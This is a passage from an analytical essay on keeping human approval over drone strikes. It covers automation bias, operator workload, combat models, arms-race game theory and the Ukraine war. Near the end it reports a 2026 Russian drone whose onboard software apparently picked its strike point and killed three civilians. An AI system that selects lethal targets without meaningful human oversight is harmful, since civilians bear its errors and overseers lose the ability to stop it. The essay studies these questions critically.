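### How approval becomes nominal

An army can require a person to approve every strike and still leave operators too little time to check each target properly. For example, an operator who receives 30 possible targets an hour would have two minutes for each, enough to look from a second angle, check the map for a school and ask a nearby unit what it can see. At 180 an hour, the operator would have 20 seconds, enough to confirm that the object looks like a military truck. At 600 an hour, the operator would have six seconds and could do little more than agree with the software, but the records would still show that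 a person approved every strike.

Even 180 targets an hour is too many, because the operator would be busy the whole time. Several studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that performance gets significantly worse when operators are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each target reaches that level at 126 targets an hour.

Time pressure is more dangerous when combined with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations, or to assume that all is well if it raises no alarm, without checking enough. Cummings and Mitchell warn that this bias becomes a significant problem as machines gain authority, but their experiment did not measure it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in a well-known aviation experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants did a simulated flight task,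 some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them and followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. The participants were not deciding whom to attack, so the size of the effect may differ for weapons, but an operator who approves targets chosen by software faces the same temptation.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 vehicles as targets and 50 of them are civilian. If operators with two minutes per vehicle catch 40 of the mistakes, they approve attacks on 10 civilian vehicles. If operators with six seconds per vehicle catch only 10, they approve attacks on 40. These catch rates are invented, but they show why knowing that an approval step exists tells us little about how much protection it gives. To measure that protection, an army would have to insert known errors among the proposed targets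 during exercises and count how many its operators reject at wartime speed.

An army under pressure can also let weapons attack unless the operator vetoes it, as in the fourth version of Cummings and Mitchell's software, instead of requiring approval. If the operator is distracted, the attack then goes ahead, whereas under an approval rule the army would only miss an opportunity. Their participants' most damaging failure was not noticing that something needed attention, so a veto is much weaker protection than approval, even if the operator has the same screen and the same 30 seconds. The Pentagon classifies a weapon that selects its own targets subject to a veto as operator-supervised rather than semi-autonomous.

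*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) reports that very low workloads also harm performance, because people with little to do become less alert and drop "out of the loop". A supervisor who has watched a swarm make correct choices for five hours may not be ready to stop the first wrong one. Removing the supervisor at that stage might have very little effect on which targets the weapons hit, even though it would be a major change in the army's policy.

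### Can better tools solve the problem?

Engineers have a good case that low fan-out reflects bad tools more than human limits when the job is moving machines and assigning them tasks. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, reports that workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if the operator controls it as a whole. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) criticises the older fan-out formulas for covering only operators who deal with one machine at a time. If each order goes to a group of ten drones, an operator who can manage ten groups can manage 100 drones, and 1,000 drones need ten operators instead of 100.

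Filtering can also help operators approve targets. If software discards nine out of ten possible targets because they are plainly ambulances, wrecks or farm machinery, each drone in the first example would need its operator every 1,800 seconds instead of every 180. The remaining cases are likely to be harder. If each takes 60 seconds, the fan-out is 1,800 ÷ 60 + 1, or 31, about three times the original figure, and a person still approves every strike. The army loses a target if the filter wrongly discards a tank, but if the filter is also allowed to approve the easy cases, a person no longer approves every strike, and a mistake can kill someone whom no operator ever looked at.

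Grouping targets is harder than grouping drones. It works when one fact is enough to decide about every target in the group. For example, an operator can reasonably approve attacks on a whole tank formation at once if no civilians are nearby. But if ten pickup trucks are on a road out of a besieged town, some may carry fighters and others families. To tell them apart, the operator has to examine all ten, however many drones are available. An operator who approves the group after looking at one truck is guessing about the other nine.

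Hunt and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that heatmaps and other summary displays can reduce workload. But operators often still need to see individual machines, for instance to find out why one has failed. Showing ten trucks as a single icon makes the screen easier to read, but it also prevents the operator from seeing that one of them is carrying a child.

The gain from better tools therefore depends on where the fighting happens. Against an armoured column in open country, ten operators might responsibly approve targets for 1,000 drones, because a few judgements cover most of what the drones will find. Over a town, where each vehicle needs its own judgement and a new one appears every minute, the same drones could need 400 operators.

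## Does removing human approval make up for smaller numbers, and must a rival follow?

A country that builds fewer drones than its enemy may get more from each one by letting it attack without waiting for an operator to approve the strike. A commander could still approve the mission and answer for it, so the country would not have to give up human responsibility. But the change makes up for smaller numbers only if the gain per drone is large enough, and it helps less if the enemy does the same.

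### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations to predict how two forces wear each other down. In the form given in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the equations for forces that fire directly at each other are:

**dR/dt = −bB**

**dB/dt = −rR**

R and B are the numbers of weapons that the two sides, Red and Blue, still have at time t, and dR/dt and dB/dt are the rates at which those numbers change. Each Red weapon destroys r Blue weapons per minute, and each Blue weapon destroys b Red weapons per minute. Red's losses per minute therefore depend on how many Blue weapons are firing and how effective each one is.

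Dividing one equation by the other and adding up the losses over the whole battle gives:

**r(R₀² − R²) = b(B₀² − B²)**

The sides are evenly matched when rR₀² = bB₀², where R₀ and B₀ are their starting numbers and r and b are their effectiveness per weapon. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness per weapon multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also has more weapons for the enemy to destroy.

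Suppose Red has 1,000 drones and Blue has 5,000. Because 5² is 25, each Red drone must be 25 times as effective as a Blue one for Red to match Blue. Now suppose autonomy raises the share of Red's drones that reach a target from one in five, the rate Ukraine's general staff gave for FPV drones in 2024, to seven in ten. Each Red drone would then be 3.5 times as effective. The square root of 3.5 is about 1.9, so Red's 1,000 drones could match only about 1,900 Blue drones.

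With drones of equal quality, Blue would destroy all 1,000 Red drones and lose about 100 of its own. With the 3.5-fold improvement, Red would still lose all its drones, but Blue would lose about 360. Those extra losses could matter in a long war if Blue replaces its drones slowly.

Red might get much of this improvement without dropping per-strike approval. If an operator picks out a tank and software keeps the drone on course after jamming cuts the radio link, a person has still approved the strike. Only the gain from letting software choose the target is a reason to drop approval.

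The result also depends heavily on which of Lanchester's laws applies. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) links the square law to direct fire, and linear laws to ancient hand-to-hand fighting and modern indirect fire, such as artillery aimed at an area. Under a linear law, strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers, not by their square. Red would then need drones five times as effective, and a 3.5-fold gain would make up for a 3.5 to 1 disadvantage. Both kinds of law leave out reinforcements, although replacing losses is the main advantage of having more factories.

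RAND, a US research organisation, used a Lanchester-style model in a 2026 study of AI and warfare. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* reports that in one comparison, 950 cheap drones beat a better-equipped force "every time". The model has no randomness, so the same inputs always produce the same winner. Different inputs could reverse the result, since under Lanchester's square law 300 sophisticated drones would beat 950 cheap ones if each were more than about ten times as effective as a cheap one.

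### Salvos of one-way drones

Lanchester's equations describe weapons that keep firing, such as tanks and machine guns. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Army War College, 2025), US Army colonel Erik Davis argues that drones behave more like missiles, which arrive in salvos. Both guide themselves or are steered after launch, do concentrated damage, and can be intercepted on the way.

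One-way drones violate the square law's assumptions in other ways too. Unlike a tank that wins a duel, a drone that hits its target can't fight again. FPV drones also mostly attack vehicles and soldiers, so Red's drones don't directly reduce the number of Blue's drones. Their operators are often out of reach as well. Davis calculates that an operator flying one drone at a time could attack an approaching tank six times before the tank came close enough to fire back.

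Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain and researcher, developed a different model for missile fights between warships. Applied to drones attacking vehicles, his salvo equation is:

**vehicles lost = (aA − dV) ÷ h**

A is the number of launch teams, and a is the number of well-aimed drones each team sends in one salvo. V is the number of vehicles under attack, d is the number of well-aimed drones each vehicle can stop, and h is the number of hits needed to knock out one vehicle. If the answer is negative, the attack fails completely. If it is larger than V, the attack knocks out all the vehicles.

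Suppose 20 teams each launch five drones at a group of ten armoured vehicles. Each vehicle can stop three well-aimed drones, and it takes three hits to knock out a vehicle.

| Drones launched | Share well aimed | Well-aimed drones | Hits after defences | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 40% | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 70% | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| 500 | 20% | 100 | 70 | 10 |

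The 3.5-fold improvement achieved little under the square law, but here it turns an attack that fails completely into one that destroys the whole column. Autonomy can therefore be very valuable to a small force if it makes an attack too strong for the defence to stop. That advantage is limited, because an enemy with five times as many drones gets the same result without improving them (last row).

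In a strike on a given target, doubling the drones' accuracy has the same effect as doubling their number, because either doubles the number of well-aimed drones. If the two sides' launch teams attack each other, the smaller side also has fewer teams to lose. Without defences, a side with one-fifth as many teams as its enemy again needs 25 times the striking power per team to inflict the same proportional losses.

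Hughes found that a weaker but well-dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger one by landing the first effective salvo, leaving it unable to fire back. The advantage of striking first is a better argument for dropping human approval than the number of drones, because a force that waits for an operator might lose the chance to fire first. But landing the first salvo also depends on range, scouting and hiding from the enemy, none of which requires software to choose targets.

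Davis still applies Lanchester to part of the fighting. He describes a "mass effect": an army has to concentrate troops to take and hold ground, but concentrated troops attract drones. Hughes's logic applies while forces are within reach of enemy drones and need to stay dispersed, and Lanchester's applies during the short period when attackers have suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors and can gather for an assault. If Davis is right, better drones help a small army stop assaults more than launch them, because taking ground still requires concentrated troops.

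Neither model has been tested well enough on drone swarms to settle how much autonomy is worth. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) notes that researchers have flown real quadcopters to test ways of herding an attacking swarm, but that these flights do not validate its formula for losses. A laboratory test that switches drones off at random would not validate the formula either, because the experimenters would have set the loss rate themselves.

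### Why the larger producer may gain more

Suppose Blue has 10,000 drones, Red has 2,000, and each side has 500 operators. An operator can manage ten drones at once, the fan-out in the first worked example on supervision. The number of drones a side can use at one time is then:

**usable drones = the smaller of (drones available) and (operators × fan-out)**

Under per-strike approval, Blue's 500 operators can use only 5,000 of its 10,000 drones. Red needs 200 operators to use all of its own.

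| Who drops per-strike approval | Blue's usable drones | Red's usable drones | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Red only | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Blue only | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 to 1 |
| Both sides | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 to 1 |

Dropping human approval doubles the number of drones Blue can use but gives Red no extra drones, because Red has none standing idle. Under the square law, Red's drones must be 6.25 times as effective as Blue's to match Blue while both sides keep approval, and 25 times as effective once Blue drops it. If autonomy also makes every drone 3.5 times as effective, that gain cancels out when both sides have it, and Blue's original 5-to-1 advantage in numbers returns.

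The smaller producer therefore has more reason than the larger one to want both sides to keep per-strike approval. That reason is stronger if each operator can manage fewer drones. At 2.5 drones per operator, the figure for a busy battlefield, each side could use 1,250 at a time, and Blue would have no advantage until it trained more operators.

Dropping approval helps Blue less than the table suggests if Blue doesn't need all its drones at once. It can hold 5,000 in reserve and launch them an hour later, or use them to replace losses. Blue may also be short of people for other jobs. Davis points out that more drones currently require more people to load munitions, adjust settings, make repairs and update the code. If Blue has enough crews to launch only 6,000 drones at once, dropping approval adds 1,000 to the attack instead of 5,000.

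Whether dropping human approval helps a side depends on its number of drones per operator, not the size of its industry. A small country that imports large numbers of drones but has few soldiers could be in Blue's position. Red might also be short of operators because many have been killed, and dropping approval would then help it too.

Requiring someone to be responsible for releasing the weapons hardly limits either side, because ten commanders could release Blue's entire stock by each approving a mission of 1,000 drones.

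*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports RAND's assessment that cheaper and more capable uncrewed weapons may favour "affordable mass" and the industrial powers that can produce it, although sophisticated weapons will keep a role. The RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for mass, deception, decentralised command and cyber resilience. Mass is the riskiest of these for the United States in a contest over small drones, since China could probably build far more of them, while deception doesn't require the United States to match China's output.

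### When it pays to follow a rival

Even if dropping approval can't overcome a large disadvantage in numbers, a government may fear being the only one that keeps it. Whether it should follow a rival depends on three quantities:

- **g** is the military gain from dropping approval while the rival keeps it.
- **l** is the loss from keeping approval after the rival has dropped it.
- **e** is the cost of the extra errors that come from dropping approval, including attacks on the wrong people, fratricide (attacks on one's own forces) and unintended escalation.

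If two equal rivals both keep human approval, each scores zero. If both drop it, their military gains cancel out, but each side's errors still lower its score. The table shows one side's score.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep approval** | 0 | −l |
| **Drop approval** | g − e | −e |

If the rival keeps approval, dropping it pays when g is greater than e. If the rival has dropped approval, following pays when l is greater than e. Suppose g is 4 points and l is 6:

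| Cost of errors (e) | If the rival keeps approval | If the rival drops it | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Drop it (2 beats 0) | Drop it (−2 beats −6) | Both drop it |
| 5 | Keep it (0 beats −1) | Drop it (−5 beats −6) | Both keep it, or both drop it |
| 8 | Keep it (0 beats −4) | Keep it (−6 beats −8) | Both keep it |

When the penalty for errors is 2 points, dropping approval is the dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. Both sides therefore drop approval and score −2, although both would have scored zero by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents lethal autonomous weapons as such a dilemma, in which a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment while a rival makes the same choice. The scenario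 illustrates the dilemma but isn't evidence that real states are in one, because its writers chose the payoffs.

When the penalty for errors is 5 points, each side prefers to keep human approval if its rival keeps it, and to drop it if its rival drops it. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt the others will help. Both sides would prefer that both keep approval, but each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a government does better on average by dropping approval if it thinks the chance that its rival has done so is above 50 per cent. In general, the threshold is (e − g) ÷ (l − g).

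*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is mainly about a race to build superintelligent AI, says that arms races of this kind are relatively common between states. It points out that verifying an agreement gives each side a reason to believe the other is complying. The payoffs stay the same, so each side would still break the agreement if the other did. In a prisoner's dilemma, believing that the other side is complying would not be enough without a penalty for cheating.

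When the penalty for errors is 8 points, a government does better to keep human approval whatever its rival does. It might still lose battles because the rival's drones are faster, but removing approval too would leave it worse off.

In a less familiar case, e is greater than l but less than g. A side then benefits from dropping approval only if its rival keeps it, so once one side has dropped it, the other should not follow. Game theorists call this Chicken. It could arise if the first side to drop approval gains from surprise but its opponent can limit the damage by other means, such as dispersing its troops.

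The table treats the rivals as equals, which hides an important problem when one builds far more drones than the other. Suppose Blue gains 3 points from using all 10,000 drones, even after Red has also dropped approval, and loses 2 from its own errors. Blue then scores 1 when both sides drop approval and zero when both keep it, so it prefers a war without per-strike approval and faces no dilemma.

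Red loses 3 points when Blue drops human approval, but dropping it too would not win them back, because Red has no idle drones to add. It would let Red make decisions faster and let its drones find targets despite jamming, but Red would also make errors of its own. If the errors outweigh those benefits, Red should keep approval even though Blue has not. Comparing l with e gives the right answer only if dropping approval recovers Red's whole loss. Red might do better to spend its money on interceptors or on hiding its forces.

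### Will competition erode human control?

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, warn that countries may enter an arms race in autonomous weapons without realizing it. They argue that "human-in-the-loop" is becoming a phrase that manufacturers and militaries use to reassure the public. They say its meaning is shifting from direct remote control to pressing a "go" button with little insight into what the weapon is doing or why.

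If they are right, competition could weaken human control without any country announcing a change, because operators could still approve every target but have only seconds to look at each one. Rivals would then learn little from a country's official policy. In an assurance game, each side would become more likely to suspect that the other has already dropped meaningful checks.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that autonomous weapons make war easier to start because fewer of the attacker's soldiers die. This is a serious reason to worry about uncrewed forces, but a weaker reason to expect per-strike approval to disappear, because an operator far behind the front line is protected whether or not they approve each target. One remedy Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose addresses the broader concern by requiring a meaningful human presence on the battlefield whenever autonomous weapons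 go into combat. Ideally, they would go further and ban weapons that make a lethal decision without direct human involvement when they fire.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the competitive pressure sound almost impossible to resist, describing a race driven by fear in which only those willing to compromise safety remain. This follows from the model only if every competitor would lose more by keeping human approval than through the errors made without it, including competitors that gain no extra drones by dropping it. A country that neglects safety may also fall behind if its drones attack its own troops.

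*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that leaders may accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction to avoid a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. That example concerns losing control of superhuman AI weapons, but leaders might reason similarly about drones. In the model, l would then be so large that almost no e would deter them. The argument is weakest in assuming that taking the risk would prevent defeat. A side facing five times as many drones would still lose a square-law battle after a 3.5-fold improvement, so it might accept the errors and lose anyway. A desperate government may still take the risk, especially if it overestimates what the software can do.

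*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the trade-off in a more balanced way. It predicts that autonomous drones will need fewer operators and respond faster, but will make more errors without human oversight. The first two effects raise g and l, and the third raises e, so whether competition leads a side to remove human approval depends on the size of each effect.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, build on Simmons-Edler and colleagues' work and argue for agreements between adversaries. They start from the economist Thomas Schelling's insight that war is not a zero-sum game, so enemies can both gain from limiting it. In a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game between equals, both sides would gain from keeping human approval. But Blue scores higher when both sides drop it, so Blue would agree to keep it only if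 Red offered something in return, or if the harm from error and escalation were large enough to outweigh that advantage.

### Do armed forces avoid unreliable weapons?

Horowitz is less worried that militaries will rush to field autonomous weapons. He told Schneider that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do, and that an unreliable or unsafe weapon by definition doesn't work well. Commanders and operators have a strong incentive to get a weapon right because their lives may depend on it. He also described militaries as fairly conservative about weapons. He said he was not terribly worried about a very unreliable US swarm causing chaos, though perhaps some other militaries deserved more concern.

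In the model's terms, Horowitz argues that e is high for the side that uses a bad weapon, so that side has its own reasons for restraint. This is convincing for errors that hurt the user. An army whose drones can't tell its own vehicles from the enemy's will soon stop using them near its own troops.

This argument is less convincing for other kinds of failure. Armies have used FPV drones in huge numbers even though most failed to reach a target. Misses are tolerable when drones are cheap, and software that often fails may still be worth using if it fails harmlessly. An attack on a civilian vehicle also doesn't endanger the operator the way fratricide endangers nearby soldiers. A government that cares little about civilian deaths will set e below the true human harm, and may drop approval when a more scrupulous government would not.

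Horowitz's reply explains why armies may avoid bad autonomous weapons, but it gives them no reason to keep a person approving each strike by a good one. If e falls far enough, an army that wants weapons that work will choose to drop approval. Horowitz told Schneider that he would not find the ethical arguments against an autonomous weapon very persuasive if it hit its intended target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old and people remained responsible for its use.

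Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, gives more reason to doubt that caution will prevail. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) notes that militaries neither demand nor expect accident-free operations. Four crashes killed 30 US service members during development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, and the Pentagon continued the programme. Under schedule pressure, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

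The Osprey shows that an organisation can badly underestimate a danger it has strong reasons to avoid, although it wasn't an autonomous weapon and the pressure came from funding deadlines rather than an enemy with a better aircraft. Scharre points out that the Pentagon did not knowingly accept that many deaths in exchange for the aircraft. Armies base their choices on their estimate of e, and pressure to get a weapon sooner can also reduce the testing that would correct that estimate.

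### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that military competition in AI was not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more rivals increase military spending abnormally fast because they are competing with each other. Spending normally grows by about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by as much as 20 to 25 per cent. Scharre cited an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on AI-related military research in 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of its defence budget. In an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he put AI's share at about 1 per cent and said the real competition was over which armed forces could adopt the technology best.

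The US budget request for 2027 weakens the spending part of Wallace's argument. It seeks $53.6 billion for drones and related programmes, compared with $13.4 billion sought for autonomous systems in 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the whole request was 42 per cent larger than the 2026 budget, well above Wallace's threshold. Part of the apparent jump in drone spending comes from a change in accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought all unmanned programmes together for the first time. Even if Congress approves the money, the increase would meet Wallace's definition only if a rival were increasing its spending in the same way.

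The label matters less for human control than it may seem. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is a better description, meaning a situation in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe. He quotes Robert Work, who asked in 2016, as US deputy defence secretary, how the United States would respond if competitors adopted "Terminators" that made faster decisions, even bad ones. A country could face that choice without an unusual rise in military budgets, since software that removes an approval step may cost very little. Scharre therefore agrees with Simmons-Edler and colleagues about much of the danger, though he expects it to take decades for fighting to become too fast for people to follow.

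Scharre also suggests a reason why e might be higher when both sides drop approval than when only one does. Automated trading programs have reacted to one another so quickly that share prices collapsed within minutes. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can impose a pause on two armies. If autonomous weapons on both sides could escalate a conflict in the same way, a country that followed its rival would add a danger that didn't exist while one side still checked its targets. That would strengthen the case for not following, provided governments recognised the danger beforehand.

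Kempkey and colleagues share Scharre's doubts about the arms-race label and also call the direction of the balance between attack and defence "genuinely unsettled". Cheap drones and widespread sensors have led to extremely heavy losses in massed armoured assaults in Ukraine, which suggests that defenders have the advantage, but future AI-enabled weapons could shift it to attackers. They also consider it plausible that wars push states to deploy AI hastily, but only if safety measures greatly reduce speed or capability and armies care more about that loss than about having reliable weapons.

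In the model, the balance between attack and defence affects l most. If defenders have the advantage, a country that keeps per-strike approval may lose more vehicles and react more slowly but still hold its territory, so it can wait to drop approval until autonomous weapons make fewer errors. If a fast first attack can destroy most of a country's launch teams, the country may be unable to recover, and its government will be much more tempted to drop approval before a war begins.

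## What has the war in Ukraine shown?

In Ukraine, software increasingly flies attack drones through their last few hundred metres, usually after a pilot has chosen the target. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, found that AI in this war mainly speeds up data processing, target identification and navigation, while people keep control of lethal decisions. Both sides have also begun testing drones that pick their own targets, and one such Russian drone appears to have killed three civilians in July 2026.

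### Who decides what in an FPV attack

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed soldiers and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). In the attacks they describe, a crew launches the drone and a pilot flies it towards the enemy, searches for a target, decides what to attack and steers the drone into it. Steering into a moving target is hard because the signal can lag by two to three seconds.

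The radio link between an FPV drone and its pilot often fails just before impact. Hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. An ordinary FPV drone that loses this link will probably miss.

Terminal guidance takes over at this point. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot can see on screen how badly jamming is affecting the signal and, if necessary, switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. The pilot then looks for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. Software flies the drone into the target, and the pilot can make small corrections if the link still works.

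| Step | Radio-controlled FPV | FPV with terminal guidance | Fibre-optic FPV | Drone that chooses its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | crew | crew | crew | crew |
| Flight to the area | pilot | pilot, with cruise mode if jammed | pilot | software, on a programmed route |
| Search and choice of target | pilot | pilot | pilot | software, within limits people set |
| Final approach | pilot | software | pilot | software |
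| If jamming cuts the radio link | drone usually misses | software finishes the attack | no radio link to cut | attack continues |

Software flies the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At 100 kilometres an hour, that takes about 4 to 36 seconds. If the link is down and a bus pulls up beside the target during that time, nobody can call off the attack. The Pentagon would still class the drone as semi-autonomous, because a person chose that particular target.

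A lock specifies which object the software should follow. To choose a target itself, the software needs a description of the kind of thing to attack, which it can apply to objects no person has seen. The same equipment may be able to do both. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap, can recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, and lock on from a kilometre away. If it highlights a truck and the pilot decides to attack, a person has approved the strike. Its maker also described to CSIS a way to load a mission in which the system finds and destroys targets within a set zone without any communication. Used that way, it would be an autonomous weapon system under mission-level approval.

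### How much terminal guidance helps

CSIS reports that terminal guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but the evidence is from interviews, some with companies that sell drone software, not a controlled test. The lower range is better supported, because Ukraine's general staff separately told Bronk and Watling that about one FPV drone in five reached a target.

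The gain from terminal guidance also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators said that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. Terminal guidance would less than double the hit rate of a pilot who already hits 40 per cent of the time. The software is better at reaching a tank than at hitting its weakest point, so a higher hit rate doesn't mean proportionally more destroyed tanks.

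The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told CSIS that its guidance module costs about $50 to $100. If a $1,000 drone hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $6,700. Adding a $100 module that raises the hit rate to 75 per cent would cut that to about $1,500. Even if the module only doubled the hit rate to 30 per cent, it would justify its price, because each hit would cost about $3,700.

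It is less clear how many drones carry this software. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. According to Breaking Defense, Bondar estimated that the military's goal for 2025 was to have AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought.

Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports a September 2026 announcement by Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the country's defence technology accelerator, that AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold that year. Even if the rise is real, pilots could still be making most strikes. If guided drones made 1 per cent of strikes before, for instance, they would now make about 10 per cent. The ministry and Brave1 have also run large trials in which each FPV drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly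 armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. Hit rates from trials like these would be better evidence than interviews, because every drone faces the same task.

The ministry's count of confirmed hits offers a rough check. Ukrainian forces recorded 819,737 drone hits on video in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). If half of that year's roughly three million FPV drones had hit 75 per cent of the time and the other half 15 per cent, they would have made about 1.35 million hits. The gap could mean that Ukraine missed its goal for AI guidance, or that guided drones hit less often than the interviews suggest. Units may also have failed to film some hits or kept many drones in stock, so the cause can't be determined from these figures.

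### Jamming, pilot shortages and smaller numbers

Ukraine has several reasons to give software more of the work, but not all of them are reasons to let it choose targets.

Pilots can keep control of a drone despite jamming by steering it through a cable. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones, which trail such a cable, now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone can see the target until impact and turn the drone away at the last moment. Kostiuk and colleagues argue that the arrival of these drones in 2024 made the contest between drones and jammers obsolete.

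Fibre-optic drones are the war's best evidence that an army can defeat jamming while a person still approves each strike. But the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range, to 20 kilometres for the Shrike. Software remains more useful for longer flights. Since late 2025 Ukraine has made heavy use of drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres against Russian supply convoys, according to the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026), which describes them as homing in semi-autonomously. Under the Pentagon's definition, "semi-autonomous" would mean that a person had selected each truck or convoy, but writers often use the term more loosely.

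A cable does not help an army that is short of pilots, because each drone still needs one for the whole flight. Terminal guidance lets each pilot hit more targets, while a person still chooses every one. Soldiers can learn to use it in anything from 30 minutes to a day. If it raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent, a pilot who flies ten drones a day would score 7.5 hits instead of 1.5.

Letting software choose targets would further reduce the number of drone pilots an army needs, and each army is trying to kill the other's pilots. Ukraine gives units points for confirmed hits, which they can spend on equipment. It is due to offer more points for strikes at longer range, partly to encourage attacks on Russian drone crews. It is hard to say how far this danger is pushing either side towards autonomy without knowing how short of pilots each side is. The National Guard's choice of fibre-optic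 drones suggests that jamming has been a bigger problem for it than a shortage of pilots, since these drones resist jamming but still need a pilot until impact.

Ukrainian officials told CSIS that their central aim is to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines, because Russia has far more troops. But Ukraine's commander-in-chief considers the two countries level in production of most drones other than the Shahed type. The war therefore provides much better evidence about a side with fewer soldiers than about a side with far fewer small drones. A shortage of soldiers can't fully explain the interest in autonomous targeting, because Russia has the larger army and is testing it too.

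### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. An experimental AI system had guided the drone, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times investigation (Kramer, 2026). Kramer's sources were drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The drone was a Molniya, which is mass-produced and looks like a model aeroplane.

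By their account, people had already made the most important decisions. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and developers had trained its software to recognise propane tanks. The strike was also part of a campaign. Ukrainian officials said Russia hit more than 200 petrol stations in June and July, according to WTOP News' *Rusia y Ucrania tienen otro frente de batalla* (2026). Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 attacks on the city's stations in the 24 days to 27 July.

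The software seems to have decided which object at the station to hit, most likely a propane tank, and how to reach it. The drone hit a wall on the way, so the three deaths may have resulted more from bad steering than from a bad choice of target. Requiring a pilot to approve the strike would probably not have protected a petrol station that Russian planners wanted to destroy. But a pilot with a live video link could have seen people running and turned the drone away.

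It is also debatable whether the drone chose its own target. A person selected the petrol station and the software selected the propane tank there as the point to strike, so the answer depends on which of the two counts as the target. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon fits the drone better than the Pentagon's does, because the software apparently matched images from the drone's camera to a general target profile.

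The evidence that software made this choice varies in strength:

- **Radio silence.** The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals, and investigators found no antennas on the drones they examined. That is good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio. But a drone following a programmed route wouldn't need an antenna either, as Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the investigation, points out.
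- **The computer.** Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. A drone that simply flew to coordinates wouldn't need one. But the module also held images of the terrain, which helped the drone to stay on course, so its presence doesn't prove that it chose targets.
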